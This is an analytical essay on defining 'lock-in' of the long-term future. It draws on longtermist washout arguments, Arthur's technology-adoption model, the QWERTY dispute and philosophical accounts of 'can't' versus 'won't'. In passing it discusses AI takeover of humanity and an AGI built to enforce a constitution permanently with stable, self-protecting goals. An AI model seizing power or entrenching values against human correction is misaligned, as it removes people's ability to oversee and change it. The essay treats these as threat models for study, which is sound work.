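# Defining lock-in of the long-term future: lasting states and events that settle the outcome

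## What a definition of lock-in has to do

In writing about the long-term future, "lock-in" means roughly that some important aspect of civilisation has become fixed, or nearly fixed, for a very long time. That aspect might be who governs, which values powerful people hold, or whether any people exist. The philosophers and researchers who use the word agree about many of the examples but disagree about what "fixed" means, which affects which events count as lock-in and which look worth trying to bring about or prevent.

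They want the concept mainly because it bears on the more basic question of whether anything people do now can predictably affect the very distant future.

### The wash-out objection

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, perhaps most heavily of all, in decisions made today. The case for it starts from how large the future could be. Tarsney points out in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that civilisation could last some 500 million years even if it dies out when the brightening Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their work, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected future population is at least 10^24. But the size of the future gives people a reason to act only if someone can influence how it goes.

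MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, takes up the objection that nobody can. On his definition, the effects of an action "wash out" by a time T if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any time after T. In symbols, let V(t) be the value of the world at time t. The action washes out by T if, for every t later than T,

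E[V(t) | action] − E[V(t) | no action] ≈ 0,

where E is the expected value given what people can know when they act. The word "predictable" matters a good deal here. Somebody who misses a train today may change who meets whom, and so who is born, and so in the end almost everything. The far future would then be very different, but nobody could have guessed in which direction, so the expected difference is still about zero.

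A toy calculation shows how an effect fades. Suppose society is always in either a good or a bad condition, with a 10% chance each century of flipping to the other. Someone raises the chance of the good condition by ten percentage points. Each century multiplies that advantage by 0.8 (one minus twice the chance of a flip), so about one percentage point is left after a thousand years and about two billionths of a point after ten thousand. If the chance of a flip is instead one in a million per century, 9.8 of the ten points remain after a million years, but almost none after a billion. The advantage lasts forever only if flips stop or become rarer fast enough.

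This is why longtermists appeal to lock-in. If society could soon enter a condition it will never leave, then changing the odds of entering it has an effect that does not shrink over time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, had already based their account of how to affect the far future on "influencing the choice among persistent states". One attraction of this approach, as *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* explains, is that it does not require forecasting the far future. It is enough to know which lasting states could begin fairly soon and have some view about which are better.

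Extinction is the obvious example of lock-in, and some people think it is the only one. They believe the effects of everything else fade, so anyone who cares about the far future should work on survival rather than on the quality of the future. MacAskill replies that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would be more than 50% likely to eventually rebuild civilisation. He also thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who occupies the region, and if the replacements would do as well as humans, the value of preventing extinction might be 75% lower than it first appears. These numbers are guesses, which he presents as his own impressions.

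His other reply does not depend on them, and seems to me the better one.

This reply concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower or kill humanity and would probably go on to build their own civilisation. Anyone who counts that outcome as a long-term loss is comparing two civilisations, so they can no longer claim that we can predictably influence only whether a civilisation exists. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that comparison and forbid others, such as comparing a future under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance.

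Past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, so a sceptic cannot rule out lock-in just because very little in history has lasted. MacAskill makes this point with a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. The analogy does not give a reason to expect the world to settle too. That depends on what caused the upheaval. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, the limited reach of governments, natural events, and the wish to improve things. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. He is less sure about competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

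Lock-in does not answer every washout argument. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, holds that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that people cannot tell which actions make good effects at that distance more likely, and he applies this even to preventing nuclear war or extinction. A lasting state would make an effect persist, but somebody would still have to judge whether the effect is good. Another of his arguments starts from the chance that an action has infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite effect. This argument does not depend on effects fading, so showing that an effect persists does not answer it.

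Influence can also fail for the opposite reason, that the outcome is already settled. This is true in some of the futures that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years, Darwinian competition might push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction whatever anyone does, or moral reflection might reliably lead it to one particular goal. They claim instead that society could stabilise many of its features, in many different forms, so that the long run depends on what happens early.

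A useful definition of lock-in has to pick out things that are still open but could become settled for long enough to matter. It should probably not require the result to be bad. Karnofsky finds lock-in scary by default but allows that locking in protections for human rights could be good.

### Five terms

The definitions rely on a few plain ideas, and a family that eats together every Sunday is enough to illustrate them.

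A *feature* is any aspect of the world that we can ask about. One feature of the family is who cooks. Features of a civilisation include who governs, which values the powerful hold and whether humans exist.

A *state* is a description of society at a given time, in a chosen level of detail. "Seven people at the table, roast chicken, an argument about football" is the state of the lunch on one Sunday.

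*Grain* is how finely one tells states apart. Suppose a family has had lunch together every Sunday for twenty years. On a coarse grain ("the family had lunch together"), the state has stayed the same all that time, but on a fine grain (who sat where, what they ate), no two Sundays match. Both descriptions are correct, which is a problem for any definition of lock-in that depends on whether a state has lasted.

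A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states: all the Sundays in order, including the year when nobody was speaking to an uncle.

*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. Suppose a family eats together at the grandmother's house because she had the only working oven the first year. By the time the others had ovens, the big table and the good plates were at her house, so the family kept eating there. If another oven had worked that first year, they might be eating somewhere else today.

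### How the term came into use

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) discusses an early version of the idea without calling it lock-in. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The paper suggests that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress internal challenges. On this account, being a singleton and lasting for ever are separate properties, and only the second resembles lock-in.

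In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) made the language of lock-in central to existential catastrophe, which he defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He described this loss as getting "locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorted catastrophes by which aspects of the future become locked in. A catastrophe could lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called one version of the terrible civilisation "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and humanity may never get out.

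Researchers then considered whether anything could last that long. In *Value lock-in notes*, Riedel (2021) argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do almost any task at least as well as humans, can have stable goals, it will be technologically feasible to fix those goals permanently. Karnofsky reported that November that part of the argument was digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo any change.

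Karnofsky used "lock-in" to mean that key features of society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He called the opposite "dynamism". He also described a future that fits neither word well, in which nobody chooses the outcome but military competition predictably fills the galaxy with the most ambitious and aggressive beings.

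In August 2022, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought value lock-in to a wider readership. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* page, last edited days after the book came out, defines it as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman published their report in October, basing parts of it on an unfinished report Riedel had written for the funder Open Philanthropy. They emphasize a change in what one could predict rather than anyone's inability to alter things.

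By August 2025 MacAskill had become less keen on the term "lock-in". In the fourth *Better Futures* essay, also published separately as Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence and says that "lock in" had caused a lot of confusion in drafts. Forethought still used the term the following March, in the title of *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

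### Three definitions and seven cases

Three definitions of lock-in appear in this literature, often without names. On the *inescapability definition*, lock-in is a state that is impossible or almost impossible to leave. On the *persistence definition*, lock-in is a state or feature that will very probably last for a very long time. On the *uncertainty-reduction definition*, a feature is locked in at a time if there was much uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and little after.

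The choice of definition hardly matters for a world dictatorship that has crushed all opposition and never falls. Harder cases can count as lock-in under one definition but not another. Several of those below come from MacAskill's essay, and the open-minded society comes from *AGI and Lock-in*.

- A regime that nobody can overthrow.
- A ruler who could change course at any time but will not.
- A society that swings for ever between boom and bust.
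- A contest between two powers, say the United States and China, for dominance over the world.
- A pleasant utopia that keeps changing and lasts for millennia.
- A society that has thought everything through and stays open to changing its mind.
- Human extinction.

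## The economists' model of lock-in, where the three ideas come apart

Economists were writing about lock-in decades before longtermists adopted the term. They mostly wanted to explain how a whole market can settle on one technology, perhaps a bad one. Their standard model is simple enough to calculate the probability of each outcome at every step. The calculation shows that three things can happen at different times: people stop leaving a state, the state becomes long-lasting, and the outcome becomes predictable.

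The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces the idea with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver wants to drive on the side most others use. At first they choose more or less at random, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it.

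### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

Arthur's model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when their old machine breaks down, so they cannot wait to see what others do. Each buys once and keeps what they bought. Two equally common types of buyer, R and S, arrive in random order. R-buyers naturally prefer A, and S-buyers prefer B. But each technology also becomes more valuable to new buyers as more people buy it, for instance because its makers learn to improve it.

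If nA people have already bought A and nB have bought B, the next buyer's payoffs are:

| | Buys A | Buys B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. Each earlier buyer adds a positive amount, r or s, to the payoff.

Let d = nA − nB be A's lead. An S-buyer gives up on B when aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB, which rearranges to

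d > (bS − aS) / s.

So an S-buyer chooses A when A's lead exceeds the buyer's natural preference for B divided by the value of one extra user. Similarly, an R-buyer chooses B when B's lead exceeds (aR − bR) / r.

Between these two thresholds, R-buyers buy A and S-buyers buy B. The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal chance. Beyond a threshold, both types buy the technology that is ahead, so its lead can only grow. Mathematicians call such a threshold an absorbing barrier because the walk never comes back from it. If the queue of buyers is endless, the walk reaches one barrier or the other with probability one.

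If A's barrier is a distance U above an even start and B's is a distance L below it, A wins with probability L / (L + U). A technology is therefore more likely to win when its supporters strongly prefer it, because its rival needs a bigger lead to convert them.

The result depends on payoffs that rise with use. If payoffs stay constant, there are no barriers and each technology's share of the market tends towards half. If they fall with use, even A's natural supporters switch to B when A gets too far ahead, and the shares again tend towards half. In both cases the order in which people arrive eventually stops mattering.

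### A contest with barriers at ten

Suppose every buyer values their preferred technology 9.5 units more than the other, and each earlier buyer adds one unit to the value of the technology they chose. An S-buyer, who prefers B, does half a unit better with B when A leads by 9, but half a unit better with A when A leads by 10. The barriers are therefore at a lead of 10 for either technology.

A's chance of winning from any lead between the barriers is the average of its chances from one step up and one step down. That means the chance rises in equal steps, from 0 when B leads by 10 to 1 when A leads by 10:

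P(A wins) = (d + 10) / 20.

A similar calculation gives the average number of purchases still to come before the walk hits a barrier, which is 100 − d².

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average purchases until a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 5 | 75% | 75 |
| 8 | 90% | 36 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

If A reaches its barrier at the hundredth purchase, 55 people own A and 45 own B. A has already won, although the race still looks close. A's share won't reach 90% until the 450th purchase, or 99% until the 4,500th.

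The persistence definition is hard to apply here. From the hundredth purchase onwards, every new buyer chooses A, and that pattern lasts. But A's market share is still changing, and will grow from 55% to a lasting near-monopoly. Whether A's victory counts as a persisting feature at the hundredth purchase therefore depends on whether we look at buyers' behaviour or at market share.

B also remains on sale throughout. If an S-buyer who arrived when A led by 10 chose B, they would lose only half a unit, and the lead would drop to 9, reopening the contest. The barrier is absorbing only because buyers in the model always take the higher payoff. This is a philosophical problem for the inescapability definition, because it is unclear whether a state is "inescapable" if people could leave it but never will.

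The subsidy needed to change buyers' choices grows with the lead. When A has 405 owners and B has 45, an S-buyer would lose 350.5 units by choosing B. A subsidy of 350 units for every purchase of B would change nothing, while a subsidy of 370 would make everyone buy B, including the people who naturally prefer A. Arthur says policy in this situation is on a "razor-edge". If the government had offered 2 units for each purchase of B from the first sale, it would have moved the barriers enough to cut A's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. This is why he thinks the timing of a subsidy matters so much when payoffs rise with use, but little when they fall.

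No single purchase decides this contest on its own, because each one changes A's chance of winning by only five percentage points. Even the purchase that takes A over the barrier raises it from 95% to 100%. Uncertainty can also return. When A leads by 8, it has a 90% chance of winning, but there is a 20% chance that the race becomes even again before A's lead reaches 10. Somebody using the uncertainty-reduction definition could reasonably say that A was locked in at a lead of 8, 9 or 10, depending on how much uncertainty has to disappear and how one measures it.

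The uncertainty in Arthur's model is also relative to an observer, who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive. Arthur calls the events that determine this order "historical small events", and they are random only because the observer doesn't know them. Someone who also knew the order could predict the winner before the first sale.

In a different random process, the Pólya urn, the outcome becomes predictable without any barrier forming. Arthur and his colleagues also used this process to model markets. One starts with a red ball and a blue ball, draws one at random, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated this process and found that the final shares could take any value but became closely predictable after some early draws. At the start, every long-run share of red between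 0 and 100% is equally likely. Once the urn holds 55 red and 45 blue balls, the long-run share will fall between about 45% and 65% with roughly 95% probability. With 5,500 red and 4,500 blue, the range is about 54% to 56%. Most of the uncertainty has gone by then, but no barrier prevents either colour from being drawn, and both will keep turning up forever.

### Path dependence in general

The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, tried to make the general idea precise. A random process is ergodic if its past eventually stops affecting it, so that the long-run probabilities of its states are the same however it began. David first defines path dependence negatively, as what happens in processes that are not ergodic. He then defines a path-dependent process positively, as one "whose asymptotic distribution evolves as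 a consequence" of its own history. The asymptotic distribution is the set of probabilities that the process approaches in the very long run. A process with only one absorbing state, which it can reach from anywhere, is not path-dependent in this sense, because it ends up in the same place whatever happens along the way. For example, if humanity were bound to die out within a million years, its history would end in an absorbing state, but its final outcome would not be path-dependent. If a process has two or more absorbing states, events along the way can determine which one it enters.

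David defines lock-in as a system entering a "trapping region", the area around a stable equilibrium that the system cannot leave without an outside force or shock. The equilibrium may be the best one available, as good as the others, or one that everyone regrets. This definition resembles the inescapability definition, except that it allows outside shocks to end lock-in. A market can be locked in by David's definition and still change completely next year because somebody invents something.

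### How the contest can reopen

In Arthur's model, two technologies compete and a third never arrives. In the example above, once A has 405 owners, a newcomer would have to offer its first buyer more than 405 units above what A offered that type of buyer when A was new. That is a large margin, but inventions are sometimes that much better. David's example is microwave transmission, which began to undermine the regulation of American telephone services in the 1950s and eventually helped bring about the break-up of AT&T.

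Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, review several models that allow for such arrivals. Ulrich Witt objected that Arthur's contest starts in an empty market, whereas real technologies usually have to displace an incumbent. Witt argued that they can do so once they attract a critical mass of users. Luigi Marengo and Paolo Zeppini added a special ball to the urn, and each draw of that ball introduces a new colour. Cantner and Vannuccini conclude that technological lock-in is "a transitory rather than a permanent phenomenon".

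Even without new technologies, one technology need not take the whole market. Arthur noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra users eventually level off. Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi proved that both can also survive when the benefits grow without limit, if buyers differ enough.

Lock-in also requires the forces that created a lead to continue. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel switched off the benefits of extra users at various points in their simulations, and concluded that there is no lock-in unless some stabilising benefit continues. In the example with 405 owners of A, if buyers stopped caring what others had bought, S-buyers would go back to B, sales would split evenly, and A's share would drift back towards half.

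But a lead can also be very hard to undo by ordinary means. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report that in simulations of Arthur's model, even changing the strength of the network effects by orders of magnitude would not normally break a lock-in. When they forced a break, the market tended to lock in to the other technology. They think escape is more likely when a third influence, such as political decisions, interacts with the market and the technology.

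In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to a different simplification. They discuss a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, so A takes the market. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, however, B would be better for all of them once there were more than thirty. Buyers who knew this could all choose B from the start. If B's owner knew it but the buyers did not, the owner could subsidise early buyers and recover the money later. A market can make an avoidable mistake only if somebody knows enough to see the better option and nobody manages to profit from that knowledge.

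This is a good objection to the claim that markets often lock in to bad technologies, but a weaker objection to the claim that they lock in at all. Foresight can even speed up lock-in, since expecting A to win is a reason to buy it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of his model, Arthur argued that rational expectations about later buyers can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

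We can't infer much from this about whether a worldwide regime could last for millions of years. Nobody controls which keyboards or telephones people invent, but the kind of world government Bostrom described could suppress threats to its position.

### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the standard English keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when the typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jamming, and the gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. As late as 1880 there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs that avoided the jamming soon appeared, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

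David thinks QWERTY won because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its early teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each new user made QWERTY cheaper and more convenient for the rest. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option. David writes that today's buyers are free to choose something else, but that their behaviour is "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten".

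He also claimed they were stuck with the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked this evidence. They pointed to signs that Dvorak himself had run the Navy tests, and to later government tests that found no clear advantage for his layout.

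In their later paper, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims people make when they call something path-dependent. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time that it would. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option and could have taken it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common. They think David's claim about QWERTY was of the third kind, and that good examples of that kind are hard to find.

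Their history of home video recorders is a useful test because it covers an early lead that did not last. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling rival VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. The larger VHS cassette held more tape and so could record for longer, which mattered to buyers. Anyone who treated Sony's lead as lock-in in 1976 would have been wrong.

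David replied that the three degrees sort outcomes by how wasteful they are, which is a separate question from whether history decided them. He also thought the third degree was defined so that hardly anything could qualify. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. And those costs may result from an earlier choice, so it seems odd to leave them out when judging whether that choice did harm. David seems right, so Liebowitz and Margolis can win the argument about efficiency without showing that QWERTY was never locked in.

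Later evidence has mostly gone against David's account. In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in the laboratory whether people would stay with an inferior product. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, recounts that they found no examples and concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists". But a laboratory market cannot reproduce decades of typing schools and trained staff, so the experiment is better evidence of how competition between products begins than of how hard it is to leave a standard once a whole economy has adapted to it.

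Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined how Sholes's typewriter worked. Its letters were on metal bars that hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the ones likely to jam. Galbraith and Kay report how often letters on neighbouring bars came up together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that Sholes had found a nearly optimal solution to the jamming problem, and that QWERTY was no accident.

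This finding does not explain why people kept QWERTY after the jamming problem had gone. Arthur had described the most common real cases in a similar way in 1983, with people adopting a technology for good reasons and too much depending on it by the time conditions change. But the finding does matter for whether QWERTY's success was ever in doubt. According to Cantner and Vannuccini, Neil Kay has argued that if we could rerun history, QWERTY would win again and again. If he is right, the keyboard is a good example of persistence but not of lock-in on the uncertainty-reduction definition, because there was never much uncertainty to remove.

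## Lock-in as a state that cannot be escaped

In Arthur's model, when a technology has just reached its barrier, a buyer could still reopen the competition at a small cost, but none ever does. Whether we call that state inescapable hardly matters for a typewriter market, but it matters more when a dictator is the one who could reverse the outcome, because one influential definition of lock-in depends on what people are able to change.

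### Ord's definition and his three dystopias

This definition of lock-in comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. MacAskill notes that Ord introduces the term while discussing unrecoverable dystopias, and describes key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming fixed "such that they are almost impossible to change". A dystopia here is a civilisation that survives but lacks most of the value it could have had.

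Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's page on dystopia gives examples of each kind.

In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the world as it is and impose it on everyone else. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar fictional example, and North Korea is arguably a real, local one.

In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this system but obeys because the others would kill them if they stopped.

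In a *desired* dystopia, most people want the world they have but are badly wrong about its value. Bostrom's example is a civilisation that has handed everything to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. It could be more complex than anything that exists today, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were going well, but there would be nobody whose welfare mattered.

Ord asks who wants each world, and the answer is also a good guide to who could end it. The rulers of an enforced dystopia could usually end it, though their subjects could not. Alexander's citizens could end theirs if they all stopped on the same day. In a desired dystopia, most people may be able to end it but not want to. So none of the three is straightforwardly a world that nobody can change, although Ord calls them all unrecoverable. Either he means something broader than a lack of ability, or his definition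 fits his own examples badly.

### Which agents, which options and what cost

Taken literally, the inescapability definition is that a state is locked in if no course of action open to any relevant agent leads out of it. To allow for Ord's "almost", we can write it as

P(a leads out of S, if i does a) ≈ 0, for every agent i in G and every a in O(i),

where S is the state, G is the set of relevant agents, and O(i) is the set of options open to agent i at an acceptable cost. This probability is about what would happen if somebody tried something. It leaves out how likely anybody is to try, which is where most of the trouble comes from. But first, somebody has to fill in G, O and the acceptable cost.

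Whether a state can be escaped depends partly on who counts as an agent. Suppose Alexander's society has a thousand citizens, and the killings stop if at least 400 of them refuse to obey at the same moment. If fewer refuse, they die. The society is then inescapable if only individuals count as agents, but could be escaped immediately if groups count too. A sensible compromise is to count a group only if its members have some way of finding and trusting each other, but then whether the society is inescapable depends on how well the regime monitors their messages.

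We also have to decide whether aliens count as relevant agents. If they do, we can hardly call any state inescapable. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an alien civilisation is the most likely thing to upset an otherwise locked-in future, since it might already be more powerful than ours at first contact. They are still willing to call values locked in even if an alien encounter ends the arrangement after a billion years.

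It is also hard to say which options people have. Suppose a fourteen-digit code would switch off all of a regime's weapons, but only the rulers know it. Citizens are physically able to type the code, but they can't disarm their rulers in the sense of knowing how to do it. This second sense seems the right one for lock-in, but it makes lock-in depend on what people know, which can change. A state that nobody knows how to leave today may be easy to leave after an invention, as American telephone regulation turned out to be. The definition therefore has to specify whether it covers only the options people have now or also those they could discover later.

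Whether a state counts as inescapable should depend on how much people would lose by leaving it, because nearly every dystopia has some exit. A population with terrible enough weapons could escape by killing everyone, rulers included, but nobody has that kind of escape in mind. In less extreme cases it is hard to know where to draw the line. A buyer in Arthur's model loses half a unit by choosing B early on and 350.5 units later, and no number in between marks the point where we should start saying the buyer couldn't choose B.

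Ord himself seems to think that a dystopia will eventually end. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, quotes him as writing that dystopias end "as they eventually must", and that humanity is then much more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse rather than fulfil its potential. On this reading, people cannot get the good future back even if the regime falls.

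Arepo concludes that "unrecoverable" is a superfluous category. If a dystopia does its damage mainly by keeping humanity on Earth until it dies out, we could class it as a cause of premature extinction. And if "unrecoverable" only means that recovery is improbable, we might already be in such a state, since nobody knows how likely humanity is to succeed from here. This is a fair objection to using the category to sort catastrophes by how much value they destroy, but a less persuasive reason to stop asking what people can still change, because two societies with the same chance of dying out early may leave their members with very different options.

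### Could change, but never will

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would build an AGI that understood the constitution and had the goal of enforcing it, and would give this AGI control of the army and police. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original version to check that the AGIs doing the daily work had kept their original goals.

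Defining lock-in as a state that cannot be escaped seems to exclude what sounds like a paradigm case. An AGI that controls all the weapons could presumably repeal the constitution tomorrow, even if it never will. Likewise, a human ruler who will never free everyone could still do so with a signature.

The objection to the inescapability definition goes like this:

1. In some of the central cases of lock-in, those in power could change society but never will.
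2. If somebody can change a state, it is not impossible, or almost impossible, to leave.
3. So these cases are not lock-in on the inescapability definition.
4. A good definition of lock-in includes the central cases.
5. So the inescapability definition is not a good one.

This is roughly MacAskill's version. He thinks the word "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, but that this emphasis leaves out cases where people shape society in a certain way and keep doing so indefinitely.

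Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's definition because it requires us to say which entities have which options, which is often hard, for example with entities "created to disprefer certain changes". Finnveden went further in a 2023 interview with the newsletter Future Matters. He said that a big part of how lock-in could happen is that people could design AI systems with stable desires, and that in that context he didn't think it made sense to distinguish strongly between not wanting to change something and not being able to.

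Two engineers could try to make a constitution last in different ways. One could build an enforcement system with no mechanism for amending the constitution. The other could include the mechanism but give the system a permanent aversion to using it. The citizens would be in the same position either way, so it would be odd to say that only the first engineer had locked anything in.

These two versions of the objection partly conflict. MacAskill's version depends on the ruler being *able* to change society. If Finnveden is right that the line between "can't" and "won't" is blurred for designed minds, it isn't clear that an AGI enforcing a constitution could do so. A critic can still use both versions, because the definition wrongly excludes central cases of lock-in where the line is clear and doesn't settle which cases count where it is blurred.

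One could reject premise 4 and use "lock-in" only for states that people cannot change, with another word for states that they could change but will not. This is consistent, but it would exclude many of the futures that made people want the term. It seems better to look for a reading of "cannot" that includes them.

### Counting only people outside power

The simplest fix is to ignore what the ruler could do and call a state locked in if nobody *outside power* could end it. The dictator who will never sign then counts as locked in, as long as nobody else can remove him. So does one of MacAskill's examples, in which Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies could all change their minds, but ordinary citizens could do nothing to end the regime.

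The same problem arises with the citizens. MacAskill expects that the population of a dictatorship after AGI would probably endorse the regime, because somebody would have designed them to. Their ruler would not need to watch or control them. He might have few guards or none, so they could overthrow him whenever they liked. This regime is therefore not locked in by the repaired definition, although it may be the most secure one anybody has described.

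The repaired definition is also too broad. Suppose a dictator whom nobody can remove has decided to hold free elections next spring. No outsider can end the dictatorship, so it counts as locked in, even though it is due to end within months. MacAskill similarly thinks a world dictatorship would not necessarily settle the future, because the dictator might later give up power or think hard about their values.

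Read strictly, the repaired definition makes every perfectly equal democracy locked in. Everyone in such a society shares power, so there are no outsiders, and it is trivially true that no outsider can change it. The definition could require some outsiders, but then a desired dystopia run by all its inhabitants could never count as locked in.

### Counting fixed motives as constraints

Perhaps a ruler with fixed motives really can't change course. Philosophers have long argued about whether this is a reasonable use of "can't".

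According to the conditional analysis, a traditional account that G. E. Moore explored in his *Ethics* (1912), a person can do something if they would do it, supposing they chose to. The dictator can free his prisoners by this test, because the guards would open the gates if he chose to sign the order. Likewise, the AGI can repeal its constitution, because it would do so if it chose to. So this analysis supports premise 1 of the objection, that those in power could change society.

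This account has a well-known difficulty. In "Cans without Ifs" (1968), Keith Lehrer imagined somebody with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so it seems wrong to insist that he is able to take one. Being able to do something may therefore also require being able to choose to do it.

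Harry Frankfurt's idea of volitional necessity better describes the rulers we are worried about. Someone with a phobia may wish to be rid of it, but Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), described people who cannot bring themselves to do something and who endorse that limit. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant, but he cared about something in a way that ruled it out, and he did not want to care less.

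Some of MacAskill's examples fit this description well. He expects that people will one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that a religious zealot might choose unshakeable certainty, or a political extremist irrevocable loyalty to one party. If such people hold power, then in a good sense they can't change course. The same is true of the AGI with its constitution and of citizens designed to be loyal.

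A dictator who cannot escape a locked-in state may still be responsible for what he does in it, even though being unable to act otherwise is usually an excuse. Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise, and few people would think better of a dictator for having made his own cruelty permanent.

The more serious problem is that many rulers who will never change do not have fixed motives. MacAskill notes that a dictator need never hear an opposing point of view. Imagine one who would give up power after a single long conversation with an honest friend, but who will never have that conversation. He stays in power because he is comfortable and has chosen staff who won't challenge him, not because he has a conviction like Luther's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institutional version, in which a very conservative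 institution keeps its AI systems away from any input that might shift their values, even if this means halting progress in philosophy. Those values might be quite fragile and last only because nothing tests them.

It is also unclear what "fixed" means once people can edit their own minds. The technology that lets a zealot make his faith unshakeable might also let him undo it. MacAskill mentions preferences that protect themselves, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and also wanting to keep that preference. Someone with such a preference may be able to change it, in which case it lasts because he *won't*. The repair was supposed to remove the distinction between "can't" and "won't", but that distinction now reappears in whether he can change his motives.

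We could call a motive fixed if hardly anything that might realistically happen would change it. This test is sensible, but it measures how likely the motive is to change, and no longer what its owner can do.

### Leaning on "almost"

Ord wrote "almost impossible", which could mean very difficult or very improbable. Only the second meaning could include the ruler who will never relent. A change can be difficult but probable. Overthrowing a regime might take forty years and thousands of lives, yet be nearly certain because the rebels are numerous and determined. A change can also be easy but improbable, as when it requires only a dictator's signature, which takes two seconds to write but may never be given.

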